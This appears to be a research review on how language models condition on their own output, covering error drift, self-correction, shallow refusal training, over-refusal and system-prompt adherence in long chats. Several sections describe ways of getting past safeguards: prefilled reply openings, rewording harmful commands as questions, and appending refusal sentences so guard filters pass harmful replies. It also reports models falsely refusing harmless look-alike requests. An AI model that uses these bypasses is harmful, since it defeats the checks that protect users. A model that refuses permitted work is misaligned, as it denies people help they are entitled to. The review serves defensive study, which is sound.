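Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, studied real conversations with ChatGPT. A second model checked 729 replies by GPT-5.2 and flagged 14.3% for carrying over something inappropriate from an earlier reply. The most common problem in the flagged replies was sticking to an earlier task or assumption after the user had changed the request. In one example of inappropriate carry-over, a user asked for code for one method of visualising data and then for a different method. The new code kept a setting that suited only the first method, which introduced a bug.

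Huang and colleagues then replaced the earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length. None of the 96 flagged cases they retested showed the problem again. This result was partly guaranteed, because a model can't carry over code it never received. But it shows that the length of the history alone did not cause the problem.

The replies in the history came from the recorded conversations, not from GPT-5.2. The model still treated them as its own, and in one case it apologised after the swap for its earlier "unrelated garbage text". It seems to do this because the text is in the assistant's turn, regardless of which network produced it. Moving the same words into the user's turn, as in the variant of the dinner-party test with a dessert plan, would check this directly.

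### Must errors accumulate?

A simple calculation seems to support aborschel's claim that small errors build up until the answer drifts. If each token has an independent probability $e$ of being wrong, then $n$ tokens contain no error with probability

$$(1-e)^n.$$

With $e = 0.001$ and $n = 1{,}000$, the probability of an answer with no mistakes is 0.37. With 5,000 tokens, it is below 0.01, so almost every answer of that length would contain a mistake.

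But errors are not independent, as with the tenant's name in the lease summary. A model that invents a detail about a novel may repeat it in later replies, as happened in one of Huang and colleagues' examples. If the average is still one error per 1,000 tokens but errors come in groups of five, a 1,000-token text contains 0.2 groups on average. About 82% of these texts then contain no errors, though the flawed ones contain many more errors each.

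Models can also recover. Let $e$ now be the chance per token that a text goes off course, and $r$ the chance per token that it returns. Over time, departures and returns balance, and the share of texts that are off course at any moment settles at

$$\frac{e}{e+r}.$$

If $r$ is zero, 63% of texts are off course after 1,000 tokens, and eventually all of them will be. If $r$ is 0.01, the share never rises above about 9%, however long the text gets. Writing one token at a time therefore makes errors accumulate without limit only if the model rarely recovers, and one can measure how often it does.

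In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) measured models' recovery from being steered off topic. They asked models to explain everyday things and strengthened an unrelated feature in the models' activations at every token of the answer. In one case, they strengthened a feature for body positions while Llama-3.3-70B explained how to calculate probability. The model began with standing, sitting and lying, then wrote that it had made a mistake and started again with a mostly sensible explanation.

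Llama-3.3-70B openly restarted in 7.4% of 4,877 answers, and the new attempt was better in 3.8% of all answers. The four other models, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, did this less than 1% of the time. Telling Llama-3.3-70B to stop and get back on track after going off topic raised its rate of successful restarts from 3.8% to 14.8%. Without the disturbance there were no restarts in 7,892 trials, presumably because the answers were good to begin with, so the 3.8% doesn't estimate how often models fix ordinary mistakes. It also leaves out answers that returned to the topic without announcing it.

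McKenzie and colleagues also gave an undisturbed model the beginning of an off-topic answer, presented as the model's own output. The model openly corrected itself 7% to 13.5% of the time, and about 95% of those corrections succeeded. The off-topic text was therefore enough to trigger a correction, so conditioning on its own output lets a model repair errors as well as making them persist.

Local momentum could also explain why a model's answers improve after it corrects itself, since the model may simply be continuing from the on-topic text it has just written. To test this, McKenzie and colleagues gave a disturbed model an on-topic opening of the same length, but without the correction. Its answers improved, but they improved 2.1 times as much after a natural correction. Recent on-topic text therefore explained about half of the recovery, and the source of the other half is unclear. Switching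 off 26 features they had linked to self-correction made restarts 25% less common, so these features account for only part of the behaviour.

Self-correction may be hard to teach by imitation. When McKenzie and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on invented examples of self-correction, it restarted more often, but its restarts were no more likely to succeed. However, they tried only one training method.

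### Text passed from model to model

In the relay that aborschel proposed, one model copies a sentence and the next copies the copy. The formula for independent errors fits this relay better than it fits a single answer. If each copy is exact 99% of the time, the sentence has a 0.37 probability of surviving 100 copies unchanged. The later models never receive the original, so a fair test of drift would run the relay twice, once as proposed and once with the original sentence attached to every copy. If the sentence changed only in the first version, the missing original would be the cause.

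*Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs* reports drift in a related kind of relay that alternates between language and images. But each conversion between a picture and a description can lose details, so the result is weak evidence about copying a sentence.

A more practical case is an agent that summarises its own history, because each new step depends on a summary instead of the original record. Wan and colleagues tested such agents on difficult web research questions. Agents that kept only summaries answered early, before running out of steps, 63.7% of the time, and these answers scored 37.4. Agents that started afresh without a summary answered early only 29.3% of the time, but those answers scored 56.0. Wan and colleagues suspect that errors in the summaries misled the agents. The summaries may instead have led agents to answer harder questions that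 the others left alone, since the summary agents' overall score was slightly higher, 27.7 against 25.0. When agents kept the last six rounds of the original record as well as the summaries, their early answers scored 63.3.

### A theory based on one attention head

An answer can also start well and turn bad partway through. In *Simple picture of how output from ChatGPT-like AI shifts from good to bad*, Johnson and Huo (2026) explain such shifts with a single simplified attention head. The vector $A$ stands for the prompt, $B$ for good content and $D$ for bad content. The head forms a weighted average of everything in the text so far. The next piece of output is $B$ or $D$, whichever has the larger dot product with that average.

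Suppose the prompt favours good content, but each piece of good content favours bad content slightly. The output then switches to $D$ after $n^*$ pieces of good content, where

$$n^* = \frac{(A\cdot B - A\cdot D)\,e^{A\cdot B/T}}{(B\cdot D - B\cdot B)\,e^{B\cdot B/T}},$$

rounded up to a whole number. The exponentials come from the attention weights, and $T$ is a constant that depends on how the model scales its attention scores. For example, let the prompt favour $B$ by 0.45, let each $B$ favour $D$ by 0.1, and let all of them get equal attention. After four $B$s, the balance is still 0.05 in favour of good content. After five, it is 0.05 in favour of bad content, and the answer turns. If $D$ also has a larger dot product with itself than with $B$, each bad sentence makes the next more likely.

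The second half of this account resembles response persistence, because the output reinforces itself. The first half is nearly the opposite, because a run of good output pushes the text off course. It also requires the odd condition that good content makes bad content a likelier continuation than more good content, which is mathematically possible only if the vector for the bad content is longer than the vector for the good content.

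The formula has little support so far. In *Competition for attention predicts good-to-bad tipping in AI* (2026), Johnson and Huo tested it on 18 combinations of prompt and model, using six models with 124 to 410 million parameters. The formula correctly predicted whether the bad content came immediately or later in 16 of the 18 cases, or 15 of 16 after they set aside two borderline cases. A rule that always predicted "immediately" would have been right in 13 of the 18. The vectors also misclassified sentences with a negation, such as "The Earth is not flat". Johnson and Huo argue that published data on harmful answers from GPT-4o fit their account, but they could not test the formula on that model because they had no access to its vectors.

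In *Many-body Tipping Dynamics of ChatGPT-like AIs*, Huo and Johnson (2026) extended the theory to many layers and noted the "massive over-simplifications" in the one-head version. The new version correctly predicted the timing in 19 of 21 cases, using only older base models of up to 12 billion parameters. The theory offers a possible mechanism for some shifts, but it doesn't yet show why a current assistant's answer goes wrong.

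### Remedies

The simplest remedy for response persistence is to remove some of the model's earlier output. Wan and colleagues compared keeping the whole history with three ways of shortening it. The first keeps only the last six rounds. The second, clipping, lets the history grow to 12 rounds and then cuts it back to the latest round. The third also clips, but keeps a summary of what it removes. The table gives the average score over the eight environments.

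| Model | Whole history | Last six rounds | Clipped | Clipped, with summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 54.4 | 64.9 | 68.9 | 68.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.3 | 58.6 | 59.2 | 57.9 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 64.6 | 66.0 | 71.1 | 67.5 |

The summaries did not improve performance on average, which suggests that breaking the pattern of old replies matters more in these environments than preserving their content. But clipping can delete a fact that the agent still needs. In the simulated household, GPT-4o-mini scored 62.0 with its whole history and 54.5 with a clipped one. In the web research task, clipping the history to six rounds worked better than removing all of it.

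In ordinary chats, Huang and colleagues replaced each of the model's earlier replies with a one-sentence summary. This cut the context to about an eighth of its length, and a judge model often rated the answers as good as or better than those based on the full conversation. Part of the reason is that 36.4% of user messages after the first in their data could be understood without the history.

Training can reduce the imitation itself. Wan and colleagues had a model propose two actions for the same situation, one after reading a long history and one after reading only the last six rounds. They then trained it to prefer the second, assuming that a shorter history produces less imitation, so nobody had to judge which action was better. In Qwen3-8B, this reduced the diagonal attention by about 11% and raised the average score with clipping from 68.9 to 72.5. In Llama-3.1-8B, the score with clipping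 rose only from 59.2 to 59.8, and the score with the whole history fell slightly. The method clearly helped only one of the two models, which is not enough to show that it works in general.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues instead used the model's answers to complete problems as a guide. They trained models by reinforcement learning on maths conversations, with a reward for a correct final answer plus a smaller one, $R_s$. To compute $R_s$ for a reply with tokens $m_1, \dots, m_k$, they gave the original model all the facts in a single message, $i$, and measured how probable it found the reply:

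$$R_s = \left(\prod_{t=1}^{k} p(m_t \mid i, m_1, \dots, m_{t-1})\right)^{1/k}.$$

A reply that depends on an outdated guess should score low, because the original model is given only the complete facts and would be unlikely to write it.

With this training, Qwen3-4B's accuracy on maths problems given in pieces rose from 77.2% to 90.3%. Its accuracy on coding problems rose from 37.0% to 55.2%, although it had trained only on maths. The final replies still resembled the previous ones when those were good, but less so when they were bad. Reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct answers produced 60% to 88% of the average gain in the four models. Models seem to benefit a good deal from practice at finishing conversations that contain their own mistakes.

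*Found in Conversation* (Chen, Wu and Leskovec, 2026) uses a similar idea without a separate reward. A copy of the model that sees the whole task at once acts as the teacher, and the model in the conversation learns to match it. Models with 3 to 14 billion parameters then reached 92% to 100% of their single-message performance. The average in Laban and colleagues' original test was 61%, though for different models. The new result shows that, at least in small models, training can prevent most of the loss while the architecture stays the same and the model still writes one token at a time.

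## Do refusals respond to the request or to familiar wording?

Response persistence may affect refusals too. Once a reply has begun "I'm sorry, but I can't", almost anything that fits will continue the refusal, whether or not the model took account of the request. But persistence can't explain why the reply began that way, because there was no earlier text in the reply to continue. The model may have responded to the harm in the request, or to wording that resembles harmful requests in its training data.

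### What sustains a refusal

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) found that safety training at the time mainly changed the first few tokens of a reply. The researchers gave 330 harmful instructions to base and chat versions of two small models. The chat version of Llama-2-7B began its replies with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time. The base version gave harmful replies to 68.6% of the instructions, but when the researchers started its replies with "I apologize, but I cannot", that share fell to 2.1%. For the base version of Gemma-7B, it fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. The base models had received no safety training, but they had evidently learned from ordinary text what usually follows an apology.

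Qi and colleagues also compared the chat and base versions token by token on written-out harmful answers. They measured the difference by the Kullback-Leibler divergence,

$$D(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_x p(x) \ln \frac{p(x)}{q(x)},$$

where $p$ is the chat model's prediction and $q$ the base model's. It is zero when the two are identical. The divergence was large for the first few tokens and much smaller after that, so a few words into a harmful answer, the chat model's predictions were close to those of the base model.

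One can see why training might stop there by splitting the probability of a harmful answer $h$ to a request $x$ into two factors:

$$p(h \mid x) = p(h_1 \mid x)\; p(h_2, h_3, \dots \mid x, h_1).$$

If training reduces the first factor to 0.001, the whole answer becomes very unlikely, even if the second factor stays as high as in the base model. Qi and colleagues call this shallow safety alignment. Several research groups have shown that refusals can be diverted when they depend so heavily on their opening.

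### Why training might leave the later tokens alone

In *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) attribute the shallowness to the base model's ability to continue whatever it has begun. They took 256 harmful instructions, each paired with a refusal and a harmful answer, and measured the probability that two Llama base models assigned to each token. The probability rose sharply after the first few tokens and then levelled off at around 0.5, for both refusals and harmful answers. If the base model can already finish a refusal, training has less to change at the later tokens.

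They turn this into a theorem by assuming an extreme form of the tendency, which they call autoregressive consistency. For any small number $\epsilon$, there is a point in the reply after which the model gives every correct next token a probability above $1 - \epsilon$. Past that point,

$$\lVert \nabla_\theta\, p_t \rVert < C\sqrt{2\epsilon}.$$

The left side is the size of the gradient, which measures how much a small change in the model's weights $\theta$ can change the probabilities at position $t$. The constant $C$ limits how much such a change can affect the scores that go into the softmax. When one token has nearly all the probability, small changes in the scores barely change the probabilities. The bound is $0.14C$ when $\epsilon = 0.01$ and $0.014C$ when $\epsilon = 0.0001$. Since training adjusts the weights in proportion to gradients, most of the adjustment would then come from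 the first few tokens.

At the measured probabilities of about 0.5, however, $\epsilon$ is also 0.5 and the bound is $C$. This adds no restriction, because the shape of the softmax already keeps the gradient below about $C/2$ at any probability. The bound becomes informative only when the model gives the next token a probability above 0.875, so the theorem describes an idealised case. Lyu and colleagues present their measurements as support for a softer version of the assumption and note that 0.5 is high for open-ended text, where many wordings would be acceptable.

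A calculation suggests that the effect is weaker in real models. In ordinary training on example replies, the loss on a token pushes up its score in proportion to $1 - p$, where $p$ is the probability the model already gives that token. At a probability of 0.5, the push is still half its maximum, and a refusal has many more late tokens than early ones. The base model's confidence can explain why training on each late token has less effect, but not why training on all of them would have almost none.

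Qi and colleagues suggest that models get little training in stopping a harmful answer once they have started it, an explanation that doesn't depend on these probabilities. People who write example replies don't start a harmful answer and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, a model that has learned to open with a refusal hardly ever begins a harmful answer, so it seldom gets feedback on how to stop one. More training on ordinary refusals would not fix this, even if the model learned a lot from their later tokens.

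### Finishing the sentence first

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a case in which Claude 3.5 Haiku began a harmful answer and then stopped. Researchers traced the internal features that influenced the text as the model wrote it. The model had detected that it should refuse, but features that promote correct grammar and consistency with the earlier text pushed it to complete the sentence. It refused in the next sentence, which began "However, I cannot provide detailed instructions".

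In this case, response persistence lasted only until the sentence was complete, and then the model's recognition of the harm could change the reply. The case shows that a model can recognise a problem before its text reflects that, but not how often this happens. Anthropic also says that its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts.

### Openings that make a model refuse

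Base models already refuse some requests without being given the opening words of a reply. In *Base LLMs refuse too*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) found that three base models refused an average of 48% of harmful requests and 3% of harmless ones. The corresponding chat models refused 90% and 3%. One of the base models, LLaMA 1 7B, refused about half of the harmful requests even though it was trained on text from before ChatGPT's release, so ChatGPT replies in the training data can't fully explain the refusals. Safety training therefore strengthens a distinction that base models can already make to some extent.

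Supplying the first words of a reply can override a model's distinction between safe and unsafe requests. Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, gave the base model Olmo-3-7B 200 unsafe requests and 250 safe ones that sound similar, such as how to kill a Python process (stop a running program). Without a supplied opening, the model refused 56.3% of the unsafe requests and 5.5% of the safe ones. When its reply had to begin with "I'm sorry", it refused over 99% of the unsafe requests and about 89% of the safe ones. The model still had access to the request, which was only a few tokens back. Its ability to tell the two kinds of request apart affected whether it apologised, but had little effect on what it wrote after an apology.

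Even punctuation can affect whether a model refuses. Olmo refused 38.3% of the unsafe requests when its reply began with a space and "Okay,", but 81.9% when a full stop and a paragraph break came before the same word. With the paragraph break, it also refused fewer of the safe requests. Its activations after the break resembled those for worked-out reasoning in its training data, and it tended to discuss the request before responding. Two Qwen models showed no such benefit, so the effect seems to depend on what followed this opening in Olmo's training data.

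Using maths problems, Wang and colleagues confirmed that an opening word can steer the rest of a reply because of what usually followed it in training, whatever the word means. They replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout one stage of Olmo's training data and trained the model again. When replies had to begin with "Chicken", the retrained model solved 37.2% of the problems, while a model trained on the unedited data solved 2.4%. They did not repeat the experiment with refusals.

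### Commands, questions and statements

A model can react to familiar wording in the request as well as in its own reply. In *Mood Matters*, Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) studied the effect of grammatical mood, which distinguishes commands from statements and questions. They took 100 harmful requests phrased as commands and had a language model rewrite each in seven other forms with the same meaning. They gave each version ten times to each of 16 chat models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, and counted a request as answered if any of the ten replies was harmful.

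Every model refused requests in some forms less reliably than requests phrased as commands. Depending on the model, the share of requests answered was 15 to 71 percentage points higher for the form it refused least reliably than for commands. These figures count the worst of ten replies, which makes the gap larger than it would be with one. For Gemma-2 2B, a smaller model studied in more detail, the gap was 60 points with ten replies and 24 with one.

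Klerings and colleagues then checked whether the models had failed to recognise the harm in the reworded requests. They trained probes to separate harmful commands from similar harmless ones, then applied the probes to all eight forms. The probes were only about 70% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing, but their accuracy hardly varied with the grammar, while the refusals varied a lot.

Klerings and colleagues found a feature in Gemma-2 2B that responds to imperative verbs. When they strengthened it on requests in other grammatical forms, the model refused every harmful request it had previously answered, whereas strengthening random features had this effect only 18% of the time. The model also refused about half to two-thirds of the harmless look-alikes it had previously answered. But everyday commands did not trigger refusals, and when the researchers weakened the feature on harmful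 commands, only 8% of the refusals became harmful answers. Both the harm in a request and its grammatical form seem to contribute to refusal, and a strong enough signal from one can partly make up for a weak signal from the other.

The researchers traced the sensitivity to the training data, where commands were heavily over-represented. When the training examples had more varied grammar, the share of requests the model answered fell from 85% to 8% for the grammatical form it had refused least often. Grammatical form had predicted refusal in the old data, so training had done little to discourage the model from relying on it.

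### Stock refusals and false refusals

A model that relies on wording will also refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, found that safety training makes this worse when the example replies open with a stock sentence such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that request" before giving reasons, as most do. They trained four base models on 1,024 ordinary instructions and 256 harmful requests, and changed only the structure of the replies to the harmful ones. The table shows how often Llama-3.1-8B then answered harmful requests from two test sets and harmless requests that sound dangerous.

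| Replies to harmful requests in training | Harmless look-alikes answered | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Stock refusal, then reasons | 39% | 2% and 2% |
| Stock refusal only | 48% | 3% and 2% |
| Reasons, then stock refusal | 60% | 2% and 4% |
| Reasons only | 71% | 2% and 6% |
| Reasons only, naming the requested action | 80% | 4% and 5% |

After training on the usual format, the model refused to explain how to blow up a balloon. After training on reasons alone, it explained how to do it but still declined to help blow up a house, calling that illegal and dangerous. However, it also answered slightly more of the harmful requests in one test set.

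A plausible explanation is that the same stock sentence fits every harmful request, so the model needs only some sign of harm to predict it, and words like "blow up" are often enough. The model has to use what the user actually wants to predict reasons that name the requested action. The position of the stock sentence matters for a similar reason. The model can predict it at the end of a reply from the reasons already given, but at the beginning it has only the request to use.

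In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) also found fewer false refusals when they trained models to reason in writing about whether a request was safe before deciding how to respond. Compared with plain training on example replies, this reduced refusals of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones from 59.6% to 42.8% in Llama-3.1-8B, from 62.4% to 24.0% in Qwen3-8B and from 36.0% to 0.8% in Gemma-2-9B. However, they counted refusals by searching for typical phrases. This could miss refusals from a model that has learned to decline in its own words, so the real improvement may be smaller.

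The models trained on reasons also gave fewer harmful replies to one set of harmful requests. A third method, which trains on pairs of better and worse replies, resisted harmful requests best in most of the tests but still refused about a third of the harmless ones. A low rate of harmful replies is therefore weak evidence that a model understands requests, unless one also checks how often it refuses harmless ones.

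### Filters that take a refusal as a sign of safety

External filters can depend on familiar wording too. A filter that judges finished replies doesn't write them, so response persistence can't explain its mistakes. In *When Refusal Looks Safe*, Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) examined two datasets that developers use to train such filters. One contains 21,286 replies to harmful requests. Of these, 10,651 are refusals, and none is labeled "harmful". In the other dataset, 114 of 19,750 refusals are. A filter trained on this data could learn to treat any reply containing a refusal as safe, even if the rest is harmful.

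To find out, Feng and colleagues added a refusal sentence to harmful replies and changed nothing else. They tried three refusal sentences and three control sentences, one of which states that Paris is the capital of France. The table shows, for each set of three, how often at least one sentence changed a filter's verdict from harmful to harmless.

| Filter | Refusal sentences | Control sentences |
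|---|---|---|
| WildGuard 7B | 37.7% | 0.7% |
| GuardReasoner 1B | 21.7% | 5.0% |
| GuardReasoner 8B | 16.0% | 5.7% |
| Nemotron Safety Guard 8B | 5.6% | 5.3% |
| Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning 4B | 4.9% | 3.6% |

These percentages are shares of all the harmful replies, including those the filter missed from the start. WildGuard initially identified only 67.4% of the harmful replies, so the refusal sentences reversed more than half of its correct classifications. The first three filters were trained on the two datasets that Feng and colleagues examined. The last two were trained on data with many other kinds of safe reply, such as explanations of the danger or offers of different help, and refusal sentences affected them little more than the control sentences did.

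Feng and colleagues also reduced the problem without retraining, by suppressing a small set of attention heads and neurons that contributed to it. Across seven filters, the average share of changed verdicts fell from 16.4% to 3.4%, and the filters still recognised genuine refusals about as well as before.

The weakness also affects research on refusals, because Wang and colleagues and Klerings and colleagues both used WildGuard to count them. In Feng and colleagues' test, adding a single sentence made WildGuard relabel a harmful answer as a refusal a third of the time. Wang and colleagues included the "I'm sorry" they had supplied in the text WildGuard classified, so some of the 89% of safe requests that Olmo seemed to refuse may have received an apology followed by help. But at a similar error rate, this would explain only part of the rise from 5.5% to 89%. Klerings and colleagues checked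 120 labels by hand and disagreed with ten. Nine of those were answers that WildGuard had labeled as refusals, an error that would make their models look safer than they were.

### Understanding a request without using that understanding

A model that refuses to explain how to blow up a balloon may lack the knowledge that this is harmless. Or it may have that knowledge, and answer correctly if someone asks whether balloons are dangerous, but refuse without using it. Training has to improve the model's understanding in the first case, and make the refusal depend on existing understanding in the second. The two cases can look identical in a conversation, so researchers have to look inside the model to distinguish them.

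The usual method is to average the model's activations over two sets of requests and subtract one average from the other:

$$d = \bar{h}_{\text{harmful}} - \bar{h}_{\text{harmless}}.$$

The result is a direction in activation space that represents harmfulness. Comparing refused requests with answered ones gives a direction for refusal in the same way. If the two always varied together, there would be little reason to think a model represents harm as anything more than a cue to refuse.

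*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao et al., 2025) found that harmfulness and refusal have distinct directions in a model's activations. Adding the harmfulness direction could make the model classify harmless instructions as harmful. Adding the refusal direction tended to produce a refusal without reversing the model's classification of the request. The paper also found that a model may internally represent an instruction as harmless and still refuse it, as in the second balloon case. *HARC* (2026) reports that in Llama-3.1-8B the two directions diverge most in the late layers, and proposes training that couples them.

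Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, studied which information a refusal depends on. The main experiment used the chat version of OLMo-3-7B and 42 pairs of matched requests with opposite moral verdicts. Reblitz-Richardson swapped parts of the activations between the two requests in a pair, covering progressively more of the model's representation of moral content, and measured how much of a full swap's effect each partial swap reproduced. For the model's moral judgments, this share grew from 5% to 66% as the swap covered more moral content. For its refusals, the share reached 27% early on and then stopped growing, while swapping only the direction for harm reproduced 33%.

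OLMo-3's refusals therefore seem to depend on a narrow signal of harm and to use little of the other moral content that its judgments draw on. But with only 42 pairs, the difference between judgments and refusals could still be due to chance, and OLMo-3 refused only about 17% of the requests with the most harmful intent, which leaves few refusals to explain. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 85% for refusals and 79% for judgments, so its refusals do draw on broad moral content. Relying on a narrow signal of harm is therefore not a general feature of how language models refuse.

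It may also matter where in the text a model decides whether to refuse. In all four models that Reblitz-Richardson examined, the refusal decision was located at a marker near the point where the user's turn ends and the reply begins. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found something similar in the middle of harmful answers. When the researchers inserted the marker that opens an assistant's turn, the activations there distinguished the harmful answer from a harmless one more and more clearly as the answer grew longer. The difference was hard to see in the activations at the words of the answer itself. The activations apparently accumulated evidence of harm that had little influence on the model's next word. This resembles the Claude case, in which the model had to reach a new sentence before its recognition of the harm could take effect.

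Some models that reason in writing before they answer can also reconsider whether to refuse. Reblitz-Richardson gave one such model, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B, reasons to refuse seven requests that it normally answered, and it refused all seven. Given reasons to comply with ten requests that it normally refused, it changed its decision in six cases, and in five when Reblitz-Richardson repeated the test. A fixed reaction to the wording of the request would not have changed, so the decision evidently depends on more than the wording. However, the seven requests were harmless, so the reasons for refusing them were bad, and the model followed them anyway. A model that went along with the latest argument in its context would have done the same. Showing that the model weighs reasons would require giving it both good and bad ones and checking whether it follows only the good ones.

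### Training the whole answer

If ordinary examples never show a reply turning from harmful to safe, developers can write some that do. Qi and colleagues made 256 sets of a harmful request $x$, a harmful answer $h$ and a refusal $r$. They trained Llama-2-7B-Chat to make

$$p(r \mid x, h_1, \dots, h_k)$$

high, with $k$ set to zero half the time and drawn from 1 to 100 otherwise. The model thus practised refusing both at the start of a reply and after as many as 100 tokens of a harmful answer. The resulting text is odd, since it breaks off a harmful answer to refuse, which is why nobody would write it in the normal course of things. After this training, the model differed strongly from the base model at later tokens too. On a test of general usefulness, where a judge compared its answers with those of an older model, its win rate slipped only from 51.8% to 49.5%.

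Qi and colleagues also tested their diagnosis from the other side. Developers often train a chat model further for a particular job, and this can weaken its refusals by accident. Training Llama-2-7B-Chat to summarise dialogues raised its rate of harmful replies from 1.5% to 23.4%. When they added a strong penalty for changing the predictions at the first five tokens, the rate rose only to 3.2%, and the summaries were nearly as good. This supports the view that much of the model's safety depended on those five tokens. (Gemma's refusals hardly weakened in the same test, so there was little to protect.)

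Newer methods extend the effect beyond the opening of a reply. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measured how strongly training suppresses each token of an unsafe reply. Averaged across three models, suppression between tokens 20 and 100 was 9.0 with training in stages and 3.3 with standard training on preferred and rejected replies.

Lyu and colleagues argue that depth alone is not enough, because a reply can turn harmful at any point. They trained Llama-2-7B-Chat to return to a refusal from many places along the reply. For each example, they sampled 32 places and trained on the one where the model was most likely to continue the harmful text. When a 50-token harmful passage came later in a reply, this model failed to recover 3.4% of the time, compared with 22.3% for a model trained to recover only at the start. The two did about equally well when the passage came at the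 start. A model can therefore learn to stop partway through its own text, but training in one part of a reply carries over only partly to others.

This training addresses why a model continues a harmful answer once it has started, but refusals could still depend on wording as much as before. In Qi and colleagues' printed example, the reply returns to the stock sentence "I cannot fulfill your request", the kind of sentence that led to more false refusals in Kim and Kim's experiments. Training the model to switch to specific reasons instead might address both problems. Such a model would need to be tested on harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, as well as on harmful requests, because a model that can stop at any point could also break off harmless answers.

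## Do instructions and safeguards hold in long conversations?

According to OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), ChatGPT's safeguards are more reliable in short exchanges, and "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows. In OpenAI's example, ChatGPT correctly points to a hotline when a user first mentions suicidal intent, but after many messages it might give an answer that violates its safeguards.

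Businesses have a similar problem with the rules they write into a system prompt, such as a spending limit. Each new message leaves such a rule further back in the context window. A trained safeguard is in the weights, not in the text, so distance can't weaken it directly. If it fails late in a conversation, the cause is more likely to be something in the conversation or a lack of long conversations in training.

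### OpenAI's tests since 2025

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes a test built from long conversations in which the company's models were especially likely to fail. OpenAI estimated that its latest models were over 95% reliable in these conversations. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), also from OpenAI, reports further training for cases in which earlier messages change the meaning of a later request. In long conversations, safe responses improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. A 50% improvement could mean a rise from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%, so these figures don't show how often the model still fails.

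OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests in which a harmful intention is usually clear only from the conversation as a whole. Astra made significant gains on all of them. It also did better than earlier models against automated attackers that adjust their approach from one message to the next. These tests are better evidence of context tracking than refusals of openly harmful requests, but they don't isolate the effect of length, because a risk that builds up slowly is also harder to recognise than one stated outright.

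### Why a rule might stop working

Suppose a travel company uses the system prompt to instruct its assistant to suggest nothing over €50. Forty messages later, the assistant recommends a €90 restaurant.

The instruction may have received less attention as the conversation grew. In that case, forty messages about the weather would have done the same damage. Or later text may have competed with it, such as the user's request for "somewhere special for our anniversary". Then that one message could have broken the rule even at the start of the conversation. Or the model may have adopted the course of the conversation. After a long exchange about grand hotels, it keeps suggesting luxuries although nobody has asked it to spend more, and a change of subject should bring the rule back. (This includes response persistence, since about half of the conversation is the model's own text.)

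Fading and competition can combine, since a competing message also takes attention away from the instruction. To separate their effects, researchers have to compare neutral text with text that conflicts with the instruction.

### Does the instruction fade?

In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (2024), Li, Liu and colleagues had two copies of the same chatbot talk to each other under different system prompts, such as one to always reply in French and one to be very happy. In each of eight rounds, they replaced the latest message with a test question and used a short program to score the answer, for example by estimating how likely it was to be French. On average over 200 conversations, LLaMA2-chat-70B gradually stopped following its system prompt.

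Li and colleagues then measured how much attention one head in the smaller LLaMA2-7B gave to the system prompt. If a head spread its attention evenly, a 200-token prompt would get a share of $200/(200+t)$ after $t$ further tokens, which is 20% after 800 tokens and 1% after 19,800. The measured share instead stayed almost constant while the model wrote a reply and dropped sharply from one turn to the next. Length alone can't explain this pattern, because the model's replies also make the text longer. They propose a simplified mathematical model in which the language model's own text stays close to the prompt's content, while the other speaker brings in new material.

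Xiang (2026), in *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, tested fading more directly. Xiang gave models two different prompts, followed both with the same human-written passage, and compared the models' activations as they read it. Since the passages were identical, any difference had to come from the prompts. Beyond the first layers of trained models, the difference shrank roughly as

$$t^{-\alpha}, \qquad \alpha \approx 0.55 \text{ to } 0.7,$$

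where $t$ is the number of tokens since the prompt. Between 16 and 1,024 tokens, it would fall to between 5% and 10% of its earlier size.

So a prompt's trace fades in neutral text. But Xiang's prompts were mostly ordinary sentences, and the Wikipedia passages gave the model no reason to use those prompts. A model that could retrieve a rule perfectly when needed might show the same fading when the rule isn't needed. The retrieval tests showed that leading models can find text from hundreds of thousands of tokens back.

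Xiang also raised the attention scores of an instruction's tokens. A mild boost made models follow the instruction more closely, but it also slightly raised perplexity and led them to echo the instruction's wording. In multi-turn conversations, the boost tended to improve adherence. However, a boost that grew with the length of the text helped no more than a constant one of the same average strength. If gradual fading were the main problem, the growing boost should have helped more.

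Some instructions need little attention once the model has started to follow them. After a few replies in French, the model's own text makes more French likely, and Xiang suggests that a prompt's language persists in this way. This response persistence helps the model follow an instruction to reply in French. It doesn't help with a ban on discussing competitors' prices, because the ban leaves no trace in the conversation until someone asks about a competitor.

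### Does later text compete with it?

In *Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation*, Kruthof (2026) kept the number of turns the same and varied what the user wrote. Seven models received 38 research briefs, each with five to eight firm constraints, and wrote a proposal for each brief over six turns. In the neutral version, the user kept writing "Continue." In the pressure version, the user asked for improvements, such as more novelty or one more component. Model judges scored each final proposal from 0 to 4 on how well it respected the constraints.

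Scores were about 0.33 points lower with pressure than with neutral messages, and the gap was nearly the same after Kruthof controlled for the amount of text. The requests in the later messages therefore mattered, as well as the number of messages. The conversations lasted only six turns, so fading could still matter in much longer ones. Unlike a spending limit, the pressure is also ambiguous, because a user who keeps asking for more might be willing to relax the brief.

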